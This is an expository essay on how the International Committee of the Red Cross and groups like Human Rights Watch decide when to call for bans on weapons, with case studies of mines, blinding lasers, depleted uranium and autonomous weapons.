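# How humanitarian institutions decide when to call for bans on emerging technologies

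## The Red Cross, its mandate and the law on weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. Five Swiss citizens founded it in 1863, prompted by Henry Dunant's account of wounded men left to die after the battle of Solferino. Its staff visit prisoners, treat the wounded, reconnect separated families and remind armies of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought and protects people caught up in them.

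For most weapons, the ICRC only restates existing law, but for a few it has asked states to change the law. It appealed against poison gas in 1918, and later sought new rules on nuclear weapons, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives) and autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. Sometimes it wanted a prohibition, which outlaws a weapon or a use of it, and sometimes a restriction, which allows the weapon under conditions. How it reached those decisions matters to any institution that must judge a technology early, including those now deciding what to say about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

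### The Movement and the mandate

The ICRC is one part of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, along with the National Societies, one per country, and their Federation. A National Society, such as the American Red Cross, is an auxiliary to its own government in humanitarian work. It needs that government's recognition and is bound by national law, but the Movement's principles require it to keep its autonomy. The ICRC is not an auxiliary to any government. It is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified, assign it tasks by name.

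A position on weapons can therefore come from the whole Movement or from the ICRC alone, and the two differ in strength. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024) adopted a resolution voicing concern about the potential human cost of autonomous weapons, cyber operations and military uses of space. Voicing concern is about as far as some 190 national societies can agree to go, since many of them are close to governments that develop these capabilities. Detailed requests to states tend to come from the ICRC.

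Human Rights Watch, a campaigning group, investigates abuses, publishes its evidence and presses governments in public. No treaty assigns it a role, and its influence depends on being heard. The ICRC, by contrast, describes itself as "not a public advocacy organization".

The ICRC's authority to propose law comes from the Movement's Statutes. Article 5 charges it with spreading knowledge of IHL and working "to prepare any development thereof" (International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 1986). States party to the Geneva Conventions sit in the conference that adopted the Statutes, so governments themselves gave the ICRC this role. The role is limited to studying, drafting and proposing law, which states then negotiate and sign. *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Maresca and Maslen) recounts that ICRC lawyers prepared the drafts behind the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their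 Additional Protocols of 1977. At recent weapons negotiations the ICRC has been an observer, free to speak and submit texts.

It is less obvious that this mandate had to include weapons. The political scientist Forsythe (2007) points out in *The ICRC* that the organisation could have confined itself to victims and left the means of warfare to others. States had banned projectiles that spread poison gas in an 1899 declaration, but Germany's first large chlorine attack, in 1915, released the gas from cylinders, and by 1918 both sides were using gas on a huge scale. The ICRC protested publicly in its 1918 appeal, then helped to promote the 1925 treaty against gas warfare. After that precedent it was hard to argue that weapons lay outside its remit.

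### Who decides, and what a public call costs

The Assembly, a body of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens who choose their own new members, holds formal power in the ICRC. No government, donor or National Society has a vote. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the Assembly "adopts its doctrine", meaning its settled policy. The President chairs the Assembly and has primary responsibility for external relations. A Directorate runs the staff, including the lawyers and medical specialists who do the preparatory work on weapons.

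The Statutes contain no special procedure for weapons, and the Assembly keeps its deliberations secret for decades, so outsiders mostly see only the last step, when the President speaks. In her tribute *Cornelio Sommaruga, President of the ICRC 1987–1999*, Spoljaric (2024) credits her predecessor personally with the decision in 1994 to appeal for a total ban on anti-personnel mines, after testimony from ICRC surgeons. The tribute may simplify what happened, since such a decision would ordinarily need the Assembly's support. The President at the time, Peter Maurer, also presented the ICRC's recommendations on autonomous weapons to states in May 2021.

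Speaking out puts the ICRC's work at risk because it needs the warring parties' permission to operate. The Movement's principle of neutrality bars it from taking sides in hostilities and from joining political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. In return, armies let its delegates through. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* give an example from May 2025, when the warring parties in the Democratic Republic of Congo jointly asked it to act as intermediary. Its staff then escorted 1,359 disarmed soldiers and their families nearly 2,000 kilometres from Goma to Kinshasa, across an active front line, which they could not have done if either side had regarded the ICRC as hostile.

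So when an army breaks the law, the ICRC begins with a private conversation. If that fails, it may quietly enlist other governments, or say in public that the dialogue is going badly. In the ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), it reserved public condemnation for cases that meet four conditions:

- the violations are major, and repeated or likely to recur;
- its delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources establish them;
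- confidential efforts have failed;
- publicity serves the people affected.

These guidelines govern accusations against a particular party. A call to ban a weapon accuses nobody and would bind every army that joined the treaty, so it is easier to reconcile with neutrality. Yves Sandoz, an ICRC lawyer, argued in *International Committee of the Red Cross as guardian of international humanitarian law* that neutrality requires distance from the political causes of a war but does not require silence about the law. That seems right, but a ban most affects the armies that have the weapon, and some of those armies belong to the ICRC's largest donors.

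In June 2005, a policy paper for Senate Republicans proposed that Congress consider withholding some or all of the American contribution to the ICRC's headquarters. Roll Call's *RPC Policy Paper Targets International Red Cross* (2005) put total State Department funding for the ICRC at $128 million in fiscal 2004. The paper's main grievance was the leak of ICRC findings on the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but it also objected to the organisation's support for banning landmines and cluster bombs. No cut followed at the time. Senators Richard Lugar and Joseph Biden rejected the idea at once, and the senator behind the paper, Jon Kyl, had no plans for legislation. The episode is better evidence of a threat than of an actual loss of funding, and it does not show how much the weapons work contributed to that threat.

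Five weeks later the ICRC (2005) published a statement on its weapons activities. It pointed out that most states, including all the major military powers, had endorsed its role on arms in 2003. It described that role as mainly direct work with governments "as opposed to public statements or comment". The statement did not mention the Senate paper, but the timing makes it look like a reply.

### From watching to asking for a ban

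The ICRC can take several positions between staying silent and calling for a ban. It has often moved through them in order, though its Statutes do not require it to.

The Red Cross starts with reports from its delegates and surgeons in the field, while its headquarters follows weapons still in development. Informal discussion of battlefield lasers began at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, before any army had used them to blind soldiers. At this stage, lawyers must work out whether the law is failing or armies are ignoring good law. Sandoz compares this with crime, where a rising crime rate does not show that the criminal code is wrong. The distinction matters because reopening a treaty gives states a chance to retreat from what they had accepted. Writing in 1996, Sandoz thought a general revision of international humanitarian law far too risky. Weapons were an exception because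 the main treaty on them had its own mechanism for periodic review.

If the worry persists, the ICRC convenes experts. It held four meetings on lasers between 1989 and 1991, and in April 1993 brought together people from armed forces, industry, medicine and humanitarian agencies to discuss mines. Such meetings produce a published record without committing the ICRC to a view. They also give it knowledge it lacks, above all about military utility, meaning how much a weapon helps an army reach a lawful aim compared with the alternatives. In a progress report on its weapons work, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2017) described how the ICRC was preparing recommendations on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. The ICRC was documenting the humanitarian consequences, analysing effects that follow from a weapon's design, and talking with armed forces about their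 practice.

The next step is to remind states of existing law, which is easy because they have already accepted it. A reminder can be enough when the problem is how armies use a weapon. When it is not enough, the ICRC may request a restriction. Its draft rules of 1956 would have required armies to chart their minefields and hand over the charts when the fighting ended, but states did not act on them. By 2005 the ICRC was asking for limits on the use of cluster munitions in populated areas, which would have left armies free to use them elsewhere.

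A call for prohibition is the last step, and it need not cover a whole class of weapons. For example, the ICRC (2026) wants states to prohibit the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ICRC also varies how publicly it seeks a ban. It pursued the laser ban largely through expert reports and diplomacy, but in 1995 it began a mass publicity campaign against mines. In *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution* (2004), ICRC legal advisers Dörmann and Maresca call this the first time the organization had promoted new law to the public. The 1918 appeal was also public, but it was a single declaration, not a campaign.

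### The rules a weapon must satisfy

A request for a ban carries more weight if the ICRC can tie it to a rule that states already accept. The earliest example of this reasoning dates from 1868. To blow up ammunition wagons, the Russian army had developed a bullet that exploded on hitting hard surfaces. A later version also exploded on soft ones, including the human body. Tsar Alexander II invited other governments to St Petersburg to consider giving up such bullets, and nineteen governments agreed to renounce explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

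Their declaration argues that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. A weapon that uselessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim and is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. The exploding bullet was an easy case because an ordinary bullet would already have put a soldier out of action, so the extra injury served no military purpose.

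This comparison became the superfluous injury rule, which forbids weapons that cause soldiers more suffering than military purpose requires. The rule is simple to apply when the extra suffering brings no military gain. When a weapon is both crueller and more useful than its alternatives, the declaration provides no way to weigh the added suffering against the added usefulness, and governments can defend almost any weapon by rating its usefulness highly. In the late 1990s the ICRC tried to define the threshold in medical terms through its SIrUS project. The ICRC still uses the declaration, and has urged states discussing autonomous weapons to settle where "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity".

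The superfluous injury rule protects soldiers, while the rule against indiscriminate weapons protects civilians. The second rule covers weapons that an army cannot aim at a military target, or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a common example, since its crews could hit a city but not a chosen building in it. The rule concerns the weapon's own characteristics, so a soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd commits an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon. Defenders of a contested weapon usually argue that the fault likewise lies with careless users. Both rules belong to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

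The Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, supplements these two rules. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Lawyers disagree about its legal effect. On a strong reading, a weapon that the public finds abhorrent may be unlawful even if no treaty bans it. On a weaker reading, the clause only means that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Even the weaker reading helps an organisation that wants to raise ethical objections to a weapon before there is a rule against it.

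Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) notes that the obligation takes up barely five lines. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has never ratified the protocol but runs its own reviews. The ICRC encourages governments to compare methods, but it has no right to see a review, so it cannot rely on this procedure to stop a weapon.

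### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

For more specific rules, states have mostly turned to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that grew out of expert meetings the ICRC hosted in the 1970s. The convention is a framework, and its substantive rules are in separate protocols that states can accept selectively. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. They can amend or add protocols at review conferences, but these decide by consensus, so one government can block a change. Dörmann and Maresca describe how some forty governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines at the 1995–96 review, but the conference agreed only on tighter restrictions. Deciding by consensus also keeps the major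 military powers taking part, and any rule that is adopted has their consent from the start.

### Dates of the main cases

| Weapon | First ICRC warning | ICRC call to states | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1918 | 1918: end its use | 1925 Geneva Protocol; 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1950: prohibition; renewed in 2010 | 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
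| Anti-personnel mines | 1956; again in the late 1980s | 1994: total ban | 1980 and 1996 CCW restrictions; 1997 Ottawa Convention |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1994: new CCW protocol | 1995 CCW Protocol IV |
| Cluster munitions | 1994 | By 2005: restrictions in populated areas; 2007: ban on inaccurate and unreliable types | 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions |
| Autonomous weapons | 2011 | 2015: agreed limits; 2021: binding prohibitions and restrictions | None as of December 2026 |

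## How a weapon gets onto the agenda

Campaigners took up all the weapons in the table above. Armies also have weapons that draw far less attention, such as fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel to create a large blast, and depleted uranium shells, which pierce armour. The harm a weapon has done cannot fully explain this difference, because campaigners set out to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had deployed one.

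### Carpenter's gatekeeper theory

Many studies of international campaigns focus on governments or on "norm entrepreneurs", the people who first argue that a practice is wrong and try to persuade others. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter put more weight on a handful of well-connected organisations. Scholars call such organisations gatekeepers, and Carpenter identified two for weapons, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Entrepreneurs bring them more causes than the gatekeepers can take on, and smaller groups tend to follow a gatekeeper's decision to adopt or decline a cause.

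Carpenter was building on Clifford Bob, who had found that a few human rights organisations controlled most of the staff, money and political access in their field. She traced a gatekeeper's power to its position in the network. On her account, a rich organisation with few ties to others would have little power.

To test the idea, Carpenter compared four weapons. Landmines and blinding lasers had been banned internationally, but when she wrote, nobody was seriously considering a ban on depleted uranium or autonomous weapons. Each pair includes one weapon already in use and one still emerging, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference.

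Testing the theory also requires a way to measure connections between organisations. In hyperlink analysis, researchers treat a link from one organisation's website to another's as a tie and look for the sites that others link to most. Carpenter and Jose (2012) found that this method identifies a network's hubs well but captures the rest of the network only roughly. It is therefore better suited to finding gatekeepers than to showing that smaller groups followed them.

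Several findings would count against the theory. An issue might spread widely without either gatekeeper's endorsement, or stay obscure after one had endorsed it. The gatekeepers might join campaigns only after others had built them. Or they might simply pick the weapons with the best evidence of harm, as any well-informed organisation would, in which case their connections would explain little.

The timing of the mine campaign fits poorly with Carpenter's argument. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch but not the ICRC, formed its steering committee in October 1992. The ICRC's leaders then preferred mines that would destroy themselves after a war, and the ICRC endorsed a ban only in February 1994. Carpenter's main critics, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), say in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* that the ICRC joined once the campaign was already gaining support. But since Human Rights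 Watch was a founder, the case does not show that a campaign can succeed with neither gatekeeper's support.

The campaign against nuclear weapons is better evidence for the critics. An association of physicians proposed it in 2006, it launched the next year, and neither gatekeeper had much say in whether it went ahead. Even so, the campaign adopted its humanitarian arguments in 2010, the year the ICRC renewed its call for a nuclear prohibition.

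### What practitioners look for

Carpenter next put the question to people who work in the field. Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held a series of focus groups with practitioners of human security, the field concerned with protecting people, as distinct from states, against war and similar threats. They wanted to know how the organisations at the centre of the network choose their issues. The answers fell into five groups:

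- the qualities of the person or group promoting the issue;
- the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it;
- the wider political context;
- the features of the issue itself;
- relations within the network.

When participants judged specific issues, they cited the issue's features and relations within the network much more consistently than other factors. So what a weapon does, and to whom, matters alongside the connections Carpenter stressed in 2011. Focus groups record the reasons people are willing to give, and practitioners have a motive to talk about victims and evidence. They have less motive to admit that they look at what other organisations are doing, which makes the finding about networks more believable.

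Replying to a reader on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that many factors besides networks matter, but that their effect often depends on how people connect one issue with another.

### How autonomous weapons got through

Academics gave the early warnings. Carpenter dates their concern to 2004, and in 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University with no experience of campaigning, began calling on states to negotiate a code of conduct. In 2009 Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and sought support from the large disarmament organisations.

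They got little. When Carpenter asked advocacy professionals about the issue that year, many were bemused. They pointed out that conflict zones held far more serious threats and that nobody had yet developed these weapons. One told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Richard Moyes, who worked on policy at the British group Landmine Action, had wanted to campaign on the issue in 2008 but could not win over his own organisation. As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

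In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed autonomous weapons in a keynote address at San Remo. Carpenter sees this as the point when the issue began to count as a valid concern. The address, printed in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012), is guarded. Kellenberger covered cyber warfare and drones before robots. He thought that programming a machine to obey IHL "may well prove impossible", and he wanted people to consider the legal and ethical questions before armies developed such weapons. But he also said that a robot could behave more cautiously than a human, and he asked his audience to look at how new technology might spare civilians. He did not ask for a ban, and the ICRC's call for binding rules came ten years later.

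Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen conclude that the speech by Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, was hardly a call to urgent action. They are right about the tone, but they rely on his remarks about automated devices such as sentry guns, and he was warier of fully autonomous ones. Their better point is that campaigners did not go on to take up cyber warfare or drones, which he raised in the same speech, so his mention of an issue was evidently not enough on its own to put it on their agenda.

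The following month autonomous weapons appeared on an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham, who worked there and later helped launch the campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year with no particular urgency. Meanwhile Moyes had left his job and founded a group called Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Carpenter noted the call in Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), and expected the group's ties to larger organisations to give it unusual influence. In the opening of her book on the subject, however, she goes straight from Kellenberger's speech to Human Rights Watch.

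On 17 November 2012 seven groups, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012) with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, argued that they would not be consistent with international humanitarian law, and called for a ban. Carpenter correctly predicted that the issue would move from the sidelines to the centre of humanitarian disarmament. Thirty NGOs attended a conference in London before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched there on 23 April 2013. By mid-May, 29 organisations had joined the campaign.

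The report alone probably didn't bring the other groups in, because a core of them had agreed to campaign before it came out. Seven of the eight organisations on the first steering committee had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had. The case is consistent with a weaker form of Carpenter's theory. Article 36, a small newcomer, spoke up before Human Rights Watch did, but the campaign took shape only once Human Rights Watch had joined. Nobody can say whether Human Rights Watch would have acted so soon without Article 36.

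### Why depleted uranium stayed outside

Armies use depleted uranium, a by-product of uranium enrichment, in armour-piercing shells and in armour. Since the 1991 Gulf War, veterans and doctors have worried that its dust causes cancer and birth defects. A coalition has lobbied for a ban since 2003, and UN General Assembly resolutions have addressed the subject since 2007. Neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch made the issue a priority.

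In a later post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter gave several reasons. The coalition's ties were mostly to the nuclear and environmental movements, with few to the humanitarian groups that had won earlier bans. The issue cut across health, the environment and arms control, and in her research such issues were often the hardest to get onto the agenda. Leading organisations also prefer causes where they can combine personal testimony with statistics and show a clear link between a weapon and an injury. There was plenty of testimony about depleted uranium, but there were few large epidemiological studies. The coalition's coordinator, Doug Weir, told Carpenter that the main open question was how much civilians had been exposed.

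A chemist who commented under the post offered a simpler explanation, that depleted uranium is less dangerous than campaigners suppose and that the danger comes more from its toxicity as a heavy metal than from radiation. Weir disagreed, citing international agencies that want contaminated sites dealt with. The dispute affects Carpenter's comparison, which assumes that depleted uranium is a comparable harm that the gatekeepers passed over. If they held back because the evidence was thin, their place in the network explains less of their decision.

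But nobody had evidence of injuries from autonomous weapons either. The difference may be that campaigners could attack autonomous weapons on legal grounds, by asking whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, without pointing to any casualties. The case against depleted uranium depends on medical findings that few people had tried to obtain.

### Rival explanations

Other scholars attribute an issue's rise to a dramatic event, a good slogan, a friendly government or visible victims. Five cases give some idea of how well these explanations fit the evidence.

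| Weapon | Victims at the outset | Government support | ICRC or Human Rights Watch support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Many | Canada | Human Rights Watch from 1992, ICRC from 1994 | Treaty, 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | None | Sweden and Switzerland, which raised the issue in 1986 | ICRC expert meetings from 1989 | Protocol, 1995 |
| Cluster munitions | Many | Norway | Human Rights Watch, in the coalition from 2003 | Treaty, 2008 |
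| Autonomous weapons | None | No leading sponsor at the launch | ICRC speech in 2011, Human Rights Watch from 2012 | Campaign from 2013, no treaty |
| Depleted uranium | Alleged, hard to prove | Norwegian funding from 2009 | Neither made it a priority | No treaty |

Campaigning against a weapon is easier when it has victims. Laura Boillot of Article 36, who had worked on the cluster munitions campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that bringing in victims' perspectives had been a large part of earlier efforts, and that this was impossible with weapons nobody had used. But whether a weapon had victims does not distinguish the weapons that became causes from the one that stayed marginal.

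Government support does not explain any better which weapons get noticed. Campaigners against depleted uranium had Norwegian funding for a professional website, research reports and trips to UN meetings, but the gatekeepers still did not take up the issue. The campaign against autonomous weapons gained attention without a government sponsor. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, 26 of them associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping made up mostly of developing countries. Britain had opposed a ban, and Norway had not joined the call for one. All three campaigns in the table that led to a treaty or protocol had a government sponsor, so sponsors probably matter more for getting a ban than for getting attention.

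Dramatic events do not explain well when campaigns against weapons begin. NATO used cluster bombs in Kosovo in 1999, four years before the coalition against them formed. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch both publicised the role of small arms in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but a wider campaign began only in 1998, after states had signed the mine treaty. Israel's later use of cluster bombs in Lebanon helped the campaign against them, but a coalition already existed to take advantage of it.

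The evidence is stronger for framing, meaning the way campaigners present an issue. The philosopher Robert Sparrow published an article titled "Killer Robots" in 2007, although Wareham credits Jody Williams, who had led the mine campaign, with coining the term. No NGO adopted the issue for years after the article appeared. The change in what campaigners demanded mattered more than the name. Sharkey's code of conduct would have drawn them into technical arguments about sensors and degrees of autonomy, whereas the veterans of the mine campaign knew how to ask for a complete ban. The coalition against depleted uranium also changed its language, and began to speak of "toxic remnants of war", echoing the accepted idea that states are responsible for unexploded munitions. The new language and an alliance with the Dutch peace group PAX won it invitations and a better hearing, but not the support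 of the ICRC or Human Rights Watch.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that a small circle of professionals runs one weapons campaign after another, moving between organisations. When one campaign winds down, they look for another that suits their skills, and they hurry because whoever starts a campaign decides how to present the issue. This fits the move from mines to cluster munitions well. It fits autonomous weapons less neatly, since campaigns on nuclear and explosive weapons were already competing for the same people and money. Rivalry with Article 36 also cannot have been Human Rights Watch's only motive, because its planning memo came five months before Article 36's public call. Their account does explain how Moyes got past the gatekeepers. When his employer would not take up his issues, he set up an organisation that would.

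Armed drones are a harder case for all these theories. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter observed that drones resonated widely with the public when few people had heard of autonomous weapons. Drones had also killed people, and both Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International worked on them. Even so, *Targeting Drones* (Nylen 2021), which drew on 38 interviews and 300 campaign documents, found that activists never settled on a common message. Some wanted armies to use drones lawfully, and others wanted a ban. Nylen also found that weaker groups had a kind of veto, because they could refuse to work with a powerful organisation and so deny its message the legitimacy their support would lend.

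In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad, as dramatic an event as campaigners could expect. A media adviser who tried to organise a joint statement told Nylen that some groups wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated to use the word. More than a month later the groups still had no statement.

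## Predicting harm: blinding laser weapons

Blinding lasers had injured almost nobody when governments agreed to ban them in 1995. With so few injuries to cite, the ICRC had to predict what these weapons would do to people, how far they would spread, and how little armies would lose by giving them up.

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and to mark targets for guided bombs. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which multiplies the light's intensity about 100,000 times. A beam too weak to harm the skin can therefore destroy the centre of the retina, and surgeons cannot repair the damage.

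### A resolution about science fiction

According to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Few governments showed interest. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments take part alongside the Movement. In the draft, they noted that armies might use lasers to blind soldiers permanently and that existing law might already prohibit this.

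*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives the fullest account of what followed. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, naturally gives her own organisation a large role. A few states that were interested in the weapons opposed the text. Most of the others had heard of plans for lasers in space but not of lasers aimed at infantry, and thought the idea was science fiction, as advocacy professionals would say of autonomous weapons in 2009. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations in November 1986 and again in 1987 and 1988, without success.

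The ICRC's staff began to watch the specialist military press and found articles on anti-personnel lasers in journals such as *Infantry* and *Military Review*. According to the *Proceedings of the Round Table* (1991), the ICRC's president said that such publications had first alerted the organisation, whereas Doswald-Beck credits the 1986 conference. Either way, the first warning came from open sources that any organisation could have read.

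Meanwhile, in September 1988, the US Army's chief lawyer signed an opinion, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, that armies could lawfully use lasers to blind enemy soldiers. The Army's lawyers argued that a laser wound was more humane than the alternatives, because shell fragments, bullets and mines also blind people and often kill them as well. They added that no rule obliges armies to inflict only wounds that heal when the war ends. They also argued that a ban would produce odd results, since a gunner aiming a laser at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it but could not lawfully aim the laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

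The lawyers also argued that Sweden's failed proposals amounted to an admission that blinding was legal, since nobody would need a new rule if it were already illegal. Sweden replied in a 1994 paper that a general principle is not enough to decide whether a particular new weapon is lawful, and that states usually have to supplement it with an explicit treaty rule.

### Four meetings of experts

The ICRC took its questions to specialists before it took a position.

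| Date | Participants | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Laser and military experts, eye doctors, psychologists, lawyers | Whether armies would make these weapons on any scale, whether they would usually blind, and whether the law already banned them | A recommendation to investigate further |
| May–June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye | Technology and medicine | Permanent blindness at a kilometre or more, with no adequate treatment or protection |
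| November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists | How blindness compares with other war injuries | An exceptionally severe disability, almost always with serious depression |
| April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, and six of the scientists | Existing law and the case for a new rule | Division over existing law, but a large majority for a new rule |

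The ICRC (1994) reported to states that a blinding laser's beam would be silent and invisible. At a range of one kilometre, it could spread to about 50 centimetres across, so a soldier could sweep it over a battlefield without aiming precisely. The report added that goggles block only known wavelengths, while a laser can operate at many. Armies already fitted small, weak lasers to rifles for training, and manufacturers could easily make dangerous versions.

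The finding that later caused the most trouble was that lasers built to destroy enemy sights and sensors need roughly the same energy and wavelength as lasers that damage eyes. An army could therefore develop a blinding weapon and accurately describe it as a device against equipment.

One participant in the 1991 meeting thought that any deliberate blinding was illegal, even of pilots. Most concentrated on infantry, arguing that blinding them was unnecessary because an army can easily put them out of action by other means. The St Petersburg governments had made the same argument about exploding bullets in 1868, but the participants still disagreed over whether the superfluous injury rule already covered lasers. Most thought that states should ban blinding as a method of warfare either way, many of them simply because the weapon was horrific. Doswald-Beck encouraged this by arguing that states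 may restrict weapons on grounds of policy, and should take particular account of the Martens Clause when they do. The ICRC could now recommend a new rule without first establishing that existing law prohibited the lasers.

In a 1995 edition of its campaign brochure, the ICRC stated flatly that existing law prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, although its own experts had split on that point. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, called this the first time the ICRC had publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law, suggesting that its 1918 protest against gas may have been a moral appeal rather than a legal one. He feared that a captured soldier found with a portable laser might face war crimes charges, and that the ICRC, which monitors trials of prisoners of war, could no longer object. Carnahan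 had cleared the 1988 opinion on behalf of the Air Force, so he was partly defending his own work, but the ICRC did claim more in the brochure than its experts had agreed on.

### "Better blinded than killed"

The ICRC convened the November 1990 meeting because governments opposed to any rule kept arguing that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one, and that many other wounds were just as bad. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a question-and-answer sheet for its campaign, disputes that soldiers would face a choice between blindness and death. According to the sheet, armies meant to use lasers together with other weapons. A soldier who fired a laser could not tell from a distance whether it had put an enemy out of action, so he would also shoot, and a blinded enemy would be less able to defend himself. There would be at least as many deaths, and many more blind survivors. Human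 Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) likewise argues that armies were developing the weapons to make killing easier.

The ICRC then compared blindness with other wounds that soldiers survive. By its figures, 60 percent of war casualties survive and recover fully over time. A person blinded by a laser would not recover, and no prosthesis can replace sight, which supplies some 80 to 90 percent of sensory information. Retraining takes a long time and requires a robust personality, but newly blinded people are usually severely depressed, often for years. The experts found that retraining worked comparatively well only for people with a good education, money and a supportive family, and even they regained only part of their former abilities. Fear of blindness would also affect soldiers who had not been hit, because they could not see or hear an attack coming.

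This was the strongest part of the case, since it relied on what doctors already knew about people who had lost their sight in other ways. It could not settle the legal question alone, because the superfluous injury rule weighs suffering against military usefulness. The US Army's lawyers also pointed out that American disability tables rated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

The numerical forecast was much weaker. Eye injuries had risen from 0.5 percent of war wounds in the nineteenth century to between 5 and 9 percent in Vietnam. The experts expected a further rise of 2 or 3 percentage points if armies used lasers only against sensors. The ICRC reported that if armies routinely used lasers to blind people, serious eye damage might account for 25 to 50 percent of all casualties.

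Carnahan used the ICRC's own medical records to test its prediction that lasers could cause 25 to 50 percent of all casualties. Of 12,958 Afghan refugees whom the ICRC had treated for war wounds, only 23 percent had bullet wounds, while fragments and mines had caused most of the other injuries. A soldier has to aim a laser as he aims a rifle, so it is hard to see how lasers could cause up to half of all casualties. Human Rights Watch gave the same range for a milder prediction, the share of soldiers in battle without eye protection who would suffer some loss of vision. Carnahan's objection seems right, but the ICRC hardly needed so high a figure, because a weapon that inflicts needless suffering breaks the rule whether it harms a few hundred soldiers or many thousands.

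### From expert reports to a campaign

The ICRC first tried to use the experts' findings quietly. It drafted a resolution for the next Red Cross conference, due in Budapest in late 1991, that would have condemned blinding as a method of warfare and urged states not to make weapons for that purpose. The conference did not take place until 1995, so governments never negotiated the text. In early soundings, a few states had resisted and most had shown no interest in a weapon that might never appear. Doswald-Beck also met officials who readily accepted limits to protect civilians but doubted that the law limited what armies could do to soldiers during combat. It was hard to persuade them with the example of lasers, because lasers are accurate and do not kill.

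In 1993 the ICRC published the findings of all four meetings in one volume and sent it to every state. That same year France asked for a conference to review the CCW, and most governments wanted it to deal only with landmines. Sweden pressed them until they agreed to let their preparatory group consider other proposals once it had made significant progress on mines. The request to the UN did not mention lasers. In February 1994 the ICRC asked states to put blinding weapons on the agenda as a step toward a new protocol.

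A thick volume of expert reports was little use for persuading politicians and newspapers, so in September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. It had no photographs of laser victims, and the gas casualties showed readers an injury they already feared. Delegates visited several capitals, and National Societies approached their governments. The president of the French Red Cross, for example, wrote to the prime minister in November 1994.

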